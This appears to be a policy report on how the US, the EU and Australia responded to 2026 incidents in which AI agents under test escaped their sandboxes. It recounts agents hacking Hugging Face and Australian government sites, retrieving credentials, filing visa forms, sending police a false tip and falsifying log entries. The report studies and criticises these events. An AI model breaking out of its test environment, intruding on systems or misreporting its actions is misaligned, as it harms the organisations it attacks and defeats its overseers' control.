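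These costly pauses show that a frontier developer can stop work at short notice when it wants to. But each company decided for itself what to pause and what counted as safe enough to restart. OpenAI had restarted ExploitGym on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Before the attack, federal policy relied on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models to the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. The order gives officials up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, down from up to 90 in a May draft. It also rules out any compulsory licence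 or clearance, according to Tech Policy Press. Even a compulsory review before release would not have covered the model that led the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the one-page document calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems, but it creates no enforceable federal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord covers several leading developers but not Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle,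 which are among the cloud companies that could cut off access to their machines.

In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee the government's approach to AI, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management; and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon.

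The Force's first case came within days. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and the model had not hacked its systems. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. The Force responded that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the Force named no penalty for failing to report.

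The Force told Anthropic to be open with the public and the organisations involved, and to help any Americans it had harmed. It expects all companies to cooperate with federal and state police. A foreign company whose systems an agent had entered would presumably count as an organisation involved, but the Force's statement does not mention foreign governments. A developer could therefore comply with the statement without telling the affected country's government anything, which would leave Washington to decide whether to warn that government.

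The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

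At a meeting on 3 December, the Accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the year. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, the fault that led to the Hugging Face attack. Five months after that attack, the companies had agreed on dates for these safeguards but had not yet done most of the work.

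### Inquiries and lawsuits

In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is conducting a broader investigation. That investigation began earlier in the year, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had announced no formal action against either company by early November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The European Union also sent both companies requests for information.

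The FTC could eventually force changes. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation might be expensive and might require it to redesign its models. But the agency's legal concern is harm to consumers, which fits a misleading safety claim better than an agent that attacks another company. Ferguson has also played down the idea that agents act by themselves, telling Reuters in September that logs showed the systems following instructions. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that they were going beyond their assigned tasks. If the FTC treats every incident as software following bad instructions, it may examine the instructions without looking closely enough at how the company trained the model.

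The investigation also covers METR, which OpenAI and Anthropic had used to study their incidents. METR wrote in August that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate, and that it had kept this in mind while negotiating the text with OpenAI. A federal inquiry could make both developers and outside researchers more cautious. A developer may hesitate to open its records to researchers who might have to hand their notes to the government.

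On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable". *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents. SGGP, citing NBC News, adds that OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 incidents when investigators asked, but had made only 27 public. No court has yet tested these claims.

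Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. Even if a court counted each of the 700 agents as a separate violation, the total would be $1.75 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI. He also wants a court order requiring the company to monitor its agents and secure its test environments. Such an order would protect people far outside California, because OpenAI cannot secure a test environment for Californians alone. xAI, by contrast, could switch features off country by country when market states objected to Grok's images.

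A few days before Bonta filed his case, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX and asked for a halt to further AI development. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of being unable to control what they build. Their request is far broader than Bonta's, and a court would probably find it harder to grant.

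### Reporting laws

The Super Intelligence Force cited no statute when it told companies to report incidents. Congress had considered bills that might have provided one. In 2024 a House committee approved a bill that would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology track weaknesses in AI systems and study voluntary incident reporting, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required developers to put advanced models through government testing before deploying them. It had not become law when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

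Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, so the law covers models that the federal framework would not.

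Yet the Hugging Face attack may not have met the law's definition. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack hurt nobody physically. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. California could therefore argue that OpenAI had a duty to report, though OpenAI could answer that a few falsified log entries do not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The legal grounds Engadget describes in Bonta's case come from older, more general laws.

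New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither state's deadline would have made the news public sooner in July, because OpenAI announced its involvement the day after making the connection. Reporting laws would matter more for incidents that a company does not plan to disclose.

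A government that receives reports also needs people who can check them. The federal body best placed to do so is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models with the companies' agreement. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. In 2023, Britain gave the taskforce that became its own institute an initial £100 million. The two sums cover different periods and neither is a current budget, but the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, began with much less public money for testing their models.

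### The politics of slowing down

Trump has treated regulation mainly as a threat to the American lead in AI. The Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (January 2026) quotes his view that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and that separate state laws create a patchwork especially hard on start-ups. The memo set up a team of lawyers, under an earlier executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration has thus been working to limit the states' powers over AI without offering a binding federal rule in their place.

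Competition with China is the administration's main reason for moving fast. The Super Intelligence Force declared that America would lead the world even as it criticized Anthropic over the visa forms. Trump has also agreed to talks with Beijing on AI incidents, so he accepts that some of the danger is shared. But he promised in late September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. A mandatory pause would appear to help Chinese developers unless China paused too. The American lead in compute weakens this objection because it leaves room for some delay, but a lead in chips is not the same as a lead in models, and nobody knows how long a useful pause would have to last.

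The companies have spent heavily on both sides of the argument. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. OpenAI could support such rules and still oppose state regulation, because a single national law would help a company that sells nationwide, particularly if it replaced stricter state laws.

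Pressure for a slowdown has also come from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for outside evaluators within the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to accept embedded evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic that month, warning that AI could kill all humans. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, had called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centres. Hawley's inquiry shows that some Republicans are also suspicious of the companies, although seeking answers from OpenAI does not amount to calling for it to stop.

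These divisions matter to other governments because domestic politics limit what the United States can offer them. If another state asked Washington to halt a dangerous training run, officials could press the company hard, and a company with federal contracts would probably listen, but officials would have no statute written for that purpose. Any American promise to stop a model would therefore depend a good deal on the developer's consent.

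### Voluntary or compulsory control

The July timeline somewhat supports voluntary control. Hugging Face removed the intruders before any government knew who was responsible for them, and only OpenAI's engineers could find and shut down the agents. Even a regulator with full legal powers would have had to ask those engineers what to switch off. OpenAI also let outside researchers work on its premises for six days in total and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR praised this openness. A company might have shared less if it expected a fine for each new discovery.

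Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. On 27 June, its staff linked the message board to a particular test but let the test continue. They were presumably under the usual pressure to finish their work, and no outside rule required them to stop the test or tell anyone. If California's figures are right, the company also kept about two-thirds of its known incidents from the public.

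METR's access was also limited. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could study and could redact any information that was not already public. The researchers could not read over a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they call unreliable. METR says that no unmarked redaction affected its main conclusions, and nothing suggests that OpenAI hid anything worse. But METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation, and other companies do not have to invite anyone. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results. For the worst cases, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data.

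The two arguments concern different parts of a response. Developers will have to carry out the first hours of containment under any law, but that does not justify letting them decide alone which incidents to report, who investigates, and when to restart a test that has already gone wrong. A legal duty on those points would not have slowed OpenAI's engineers on 20 July, and a duty to stop and report on 27 June might have prevented the attack. It would also have alerted American officials to the problem two weeks before the agents reached another company's servers.

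## The European Union's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in the United States and sell their products in Europe, which makes the European Union a market state. It has no direct control over the machines where the summer's incidents began. Its influence comes from the AI Act, which binds any company that sells a general-purpose model to Europeans, wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for the most capable models, and its questions to the two companies are the first test of the reach of these powers.

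### The duty to report

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", document them, and set out possible corrective measures. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had adopted a comparable rule for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, though California's law took effect in January 2026. The Commission has published a template for the reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

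The Act does not specify how many days "undue delay" means, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to one way of complying with the Act, sets deadlines in days. The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. They have promised to send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time of learning that one of their models was involved in an incident.

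| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law on fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

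The code goes further than the Act on hacking. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not include cybersecurity breaches, so a break-in counts only if it also causes one of the listed harms, such as serious harm to property. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about the confusion. A developer that has signed the code has less room to dispute those terms when its agents break into another company.

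On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so its first report was due by 25 July under the five-day limit. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's role became public, Commission officials said that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic and that both had briefed them, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express.

### What the Commission can do to a company abroad

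For the first year of the reporting duty, the AI Office could not penalize companies for ignoring it. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, describes a year of support and "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Developers still have until August 2027 to comply for models on sale before August 2025, but the models OpenAI and Anthropic named in the summer's incidents are newer.

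The AI Office can now demand documents and information from a company. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must provide access. A draft of the detailed rules would let the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that could track such an evaluation. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, supported that provision because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt its model to them.

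The Commission can also tell the company to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU.

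OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025 was over $20 billion, according to its finance chief, as reported in Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The maximum fine, at three per cent of that revenue, would be about $600 million. The €15 million figure would only matter for a company with turnover below €500 million. This estimate is rough, because annualised revenue projects a whole year's sales from a shorter period, and a fine imposed in 2027 would depend on OpenAI's turnover in 2026. The Commission would also have to weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, and could impose much less than the maximum. Even a tenth of the maximum would be more than 30 times what California could collect if a court counted each of the 700 attacking agents as a separate violation.

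Orders to withdraw a model are harder to use. OpenAI never offered the main model involved in the July attack for sale, so there was nothing to withdraw from the European market. The Commission could restrict the models OpenAI sells in Europe, but European customers would then lose a product while the tests in the United States continued.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools, but points out that a developer can say it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. He would like regulators to specify which precautions they could require, possibly including cutting models off from the internet until the developer has dealt with a safety fault. Cutting off internet access could have prevented the July attack, but only if the Act lets the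 Commission regulate a developer's internal tests.

### The requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative before August and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their paperwork ready. By October the Commission had sent more than 30 requests, on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express.

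Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in two speeches. On 9 October she opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who advise the AI Office. She said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), evaluation by outsiders, and how developers monitor the use of their models. She repeated the three topics in Dublin on 14 October. She did not name the recipients in either speech, although in the first she mentioned losses of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that test models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

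On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests.

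Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon on 9 November that the AI Office had received incident reports but had no overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents had been doing. The office had therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions the previous Friday, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible and which incidents had taken place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her account. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says that the Commission approached the companies in October and asked whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. Bloomberg and Virkkunen may be describing different letters.

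The number of incidents matters because a company can report each serious case on time and still leave the regulator unaware of a pattern. The early signs of trouble at OpenAI, such as the agents' message board, caused no harm that would count under the Act, but together they were a clear warning. If California is right in alleging at least 80 other incidents, the number Virkkunen asked for could be large.

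The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from the same two companies on the day Virkkunen spoke in Dublin. The FTC and the AI Office were acting under different laws, but a joint response would at least have let them compare the companies' answers.

### Hugging Face and RubyGems

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it did not formally report an earlier incident involving RubyGems, an online registry where programmers download code packages. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May. The researchers said the agents had, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw.

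A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

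Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly and reporting only the gravest cases. That reading has some support in the law, because nobody has shown that the agents damaged RubyGems. If the researchers are right, the attack may have failed, and the Act does not clearly require companies to report near misses. The intrusion into the German-language website is also hard to describe as serious harm to property, although the owner lost control of part of the site. If the owner lives in the EU, OpenAI did not report an incident that affected an EU resident.

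Another difficulty is that the code's reporting deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its agents badly has longer to report what they do. In the RubyGems case, outsiders published their findings roughly four months after the event. The AI Office therefore has good reason to ask about monitoring and containment as well as individual incidents.

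The Commission had warned developers at the start of September to take reporting seriously. That month, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework to report such cases faster. It did so after the researchers had published, so it was probably responding to publicity at least as much as to the AI Office. Google also said on 18 September that a Gemini model had guessed three companies' passwords and entered their systems during a security test.

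### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its developer places it on the market. If this exemption covers the internal tests that led to the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic may not have had to report the break-ins to the AI Office, and the Commission may have no legal basis for a fine.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* mentions this exception but reports that specialists still consider the Act inapplicable to the summer's incidents. The exception would help the Commission if it covered the agents' attacks on real servers, but the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That describes a planned field trial, such as putting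 a diagnostic tool in a hospital for a month, whereas OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside a sandbox.

The Commission has taken a broader view, though its officials have described it differently. It told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Punto Informatico reports, in Italian, that a Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account, in which the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AFP that the law is enforceable "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the internal market.

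If the Act's duties cover the whole lifecycle, OpenAI should have assessed the risk of an escape before it launched the test with some safeguards switched off, and the Commission could fine it for failing to do so even if no agent had got out. If the Act applies only after an escape, it can require a report and repairs but cannot easily require the precautions that would have kept the agents inside. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but a case on that ground would depend on the duties covering the whole lifecycle.

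Some of the Act's supporters criticize the Commission's view. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, the Act's lead negotiator, have written that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. Benifei nevertheless told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs over dangerous models on the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on models still being tested. He calls the Act "product legislation" because it is built on concepts such as placing a product on the market, and an unreleased model has not been placed on the market.

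Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. The exemption is one reason to take that warning seriously. The attackers in July ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI was already selling Sol, so it could not easily claim that Sol was still awaiting release. A developer whose escaped agents ran only on an unreleased model would have a stronger claim to the exemption.

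Whether an incident is reported could also depend on how much harm it does. The attack on Hugging Face did obvious damage, and the victim announced it. A quieter escape might do no damage, and the victim might never notice it. The developer could then decide in good faith that it had nothing to report, and no one outside the company would know enough to disagree. The most capable models are likely to spend some time in internal testing before release, so unreported incidents could involve the systems that regulators most want to hear about.

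Even on the narrower reading, the Commission has to show an effect on the EU market. The official quoted by Euronews treated that effect as settled in the case of Hugging Face, an American company with users worldwide. Weeks later, Virkkunen said that the AI Office was still asking which incidents had occurred in Europe. If OpenAI contests a fine, the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide how much harm in Europe is enough, and when the law applies to a model that is being tested.

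### Pressure from Washington

The Commission is testing a new law on American companies while the US president objects to its older ones. Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms, according to The Next Web. The EU imposed billions of euros in penalties on big technology companies that week, including the Google fine, Fortune (2026) reports. Help Net Security expected the AI Office's new powers to add to the strain (*EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

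The fines show that American threats do not always stop the Commission. But an EU official admitted anonymously to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, because Europe depends on American technology. This dependence probably makes the Commission more reluctant to order a model's withdrawal than to impose a fine. A fine mainly hurts the company, whereas withdrawing a widely used model would also interrupt work at European businesses and public bodies, which would complain to their own governments. Many of these businesses and public bodies also rely on American cloud companies, so a trade dispute could spread well beyond AI models.

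Access to models has already been a problem. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in the spring, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic agreed in June to share the model with the EU, after months of requests. The New Indian Express links the delay in testing Mythos to US export control orders, and the anonymous official said the same thing could happen again.

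Regnier had promised that the Commission would get access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began. A company that refuses now risks a fine. But if the US government forbids it to hand over the model, the company has to break either American or European law, and it will probably obey the government that controls its headquarters and its chips. The Commission's power to evaluate a model therefore depends partly on the US government's consent.

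The EU has also retreated on other parts of its AI policy. Amendments that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement does not affect the rules for general-purpose models, so it does not directly weaken the inquiry. But it shows that EU governments and legislators were willing to give companies more time, which may encourage OpenAI and Anthropic to press for more time too.

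The Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to hold developers responsible for harm, and has not proposed a replacement, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. A European company harmed by an escaped agent could still turn to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Gori notes that this directive lets a manufacturer argue that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. That defence closely fits the case of an agent that broke out of a test, unless courts also ask what the developer did to prevent the escape.

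The AI Office has around 125 staff for all its work, which Benifei and Pandit both consider far too few. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has proposed talks with the leading developers on how to "pace" the technology. Those talks would need the goodwill of companies that her officials are questioning, and would achieve little without Washington's support.

### The inquiry in December 2026

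At the start of December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies. A request for information is a step before an investigation and implies no finding against the company, though several news outlets had been calling this an investigation since October.

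People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. Proceedings would commit the Commission to a legal theory about internal testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic would then have a reason to challenge. By December, at least five months will have passed since the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since shut down the model that led the attack, so any European order would have to concern the company's future tests.

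## Australia and the OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia. This federal agency administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach from OpenAI twelve weeks later.

Australia was an affected state with no authority over OpenAI's engineers, but planned data centres gave it bargaining power with the company. OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to be the main buyer of computing power from large data centres that developers planned to build in Australia. The projects were still awaiting clearance in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Since the breach, Australian politicians have been working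 out how much access to the companies' models they can ask for in return for clearance.

### What the agents accessed

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics. According to a company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products.

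The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics.

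The portal holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. The information it took has since become public, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

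In its first notice to Services Australia, in September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its public statement at the end of that month it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the first notice might not have replaced the credentials.

OpenAI's review also found activity on other Australian sites. The company disclosed three in its statement and a fourth later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*.

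| Site | What OpenAI's agents did |
|---|---|
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Queried a public crime map and received configuration details, operational logs and website metadata |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that appear to have been public; tried to bypass access controls and failed |
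| New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service | Used specially written queries on a fire-history service to infer details of its database that were not meant to be public |

OpenAI says its agents did not access records of individual patients or crimes at the first three sites. It is unclear whether the Victorian information should have been open to outsiders, since that depends on the health agency's access policies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice from OpenAI about one more government site, which would bring the total to six. That count is less certain because Bot Mutiny is a small website that tracks such incidents.

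### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, after reviewing earlier agent runs in response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told nobody in Australia for another 29 days. During that time its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and did not mention the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told parliament that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had.

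At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The company reported a "security vulnerability", explained that one of its own models had used it, recommended that the agency investigate, and offered a briefing.

On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They show that staff checked the inbox once a day and found OpenAI's email at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, they began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and the agency's head of information security gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up". The team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

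Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. It did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

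The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach on 24 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October Kwon apologised again in person, at a hearing of parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney. He said the company had delayed giving notice because it wanted to establish more facts, and had learned that it should notify even with partial information.

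The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 55 of those days and knew but said nothing for at least 29. The Australian government was responsible for the nine further days before the news reached the prime minister's office. That would also be the easiest delay to avoid, because a government can set up a contact point for developers, staffed around the clock, without passing a law.

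### Why Australia depended on OpenAI

Information Age reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The agent had come in through a public page and left no obvious damage or demand for money. Hugging Face noticed its intruders but could not tell whose model they were running on. Better monitoring at Services Australia might have revealed strange commands on a server, but the evidence that tied those commands to a question about skin medicines was in OpenAI's records.

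OpenAI found the breach only by searching those records afterwards, in a review that now costs it more than $500,000 a day. The Australian government could not have run that search, and no rule obliged the company to share the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the hearing that they could decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities. Australia could not count on the US government to pass on a warning either, because the US did not tell AI companies to report such incidents until October.

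If Australia had applied the five-day reporting limit in the EU's code of practice for serious cybersecurity breaches, it would have received notice by about 17 August. The limit would not have shortened the first 55 days, before OpenAI knew of the breach. Someone has to watch the agents while they run to shorten that period, which is one reason Australian politicians became interested in putting evaluators inside the companies.

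### From data centre rules to safety rules

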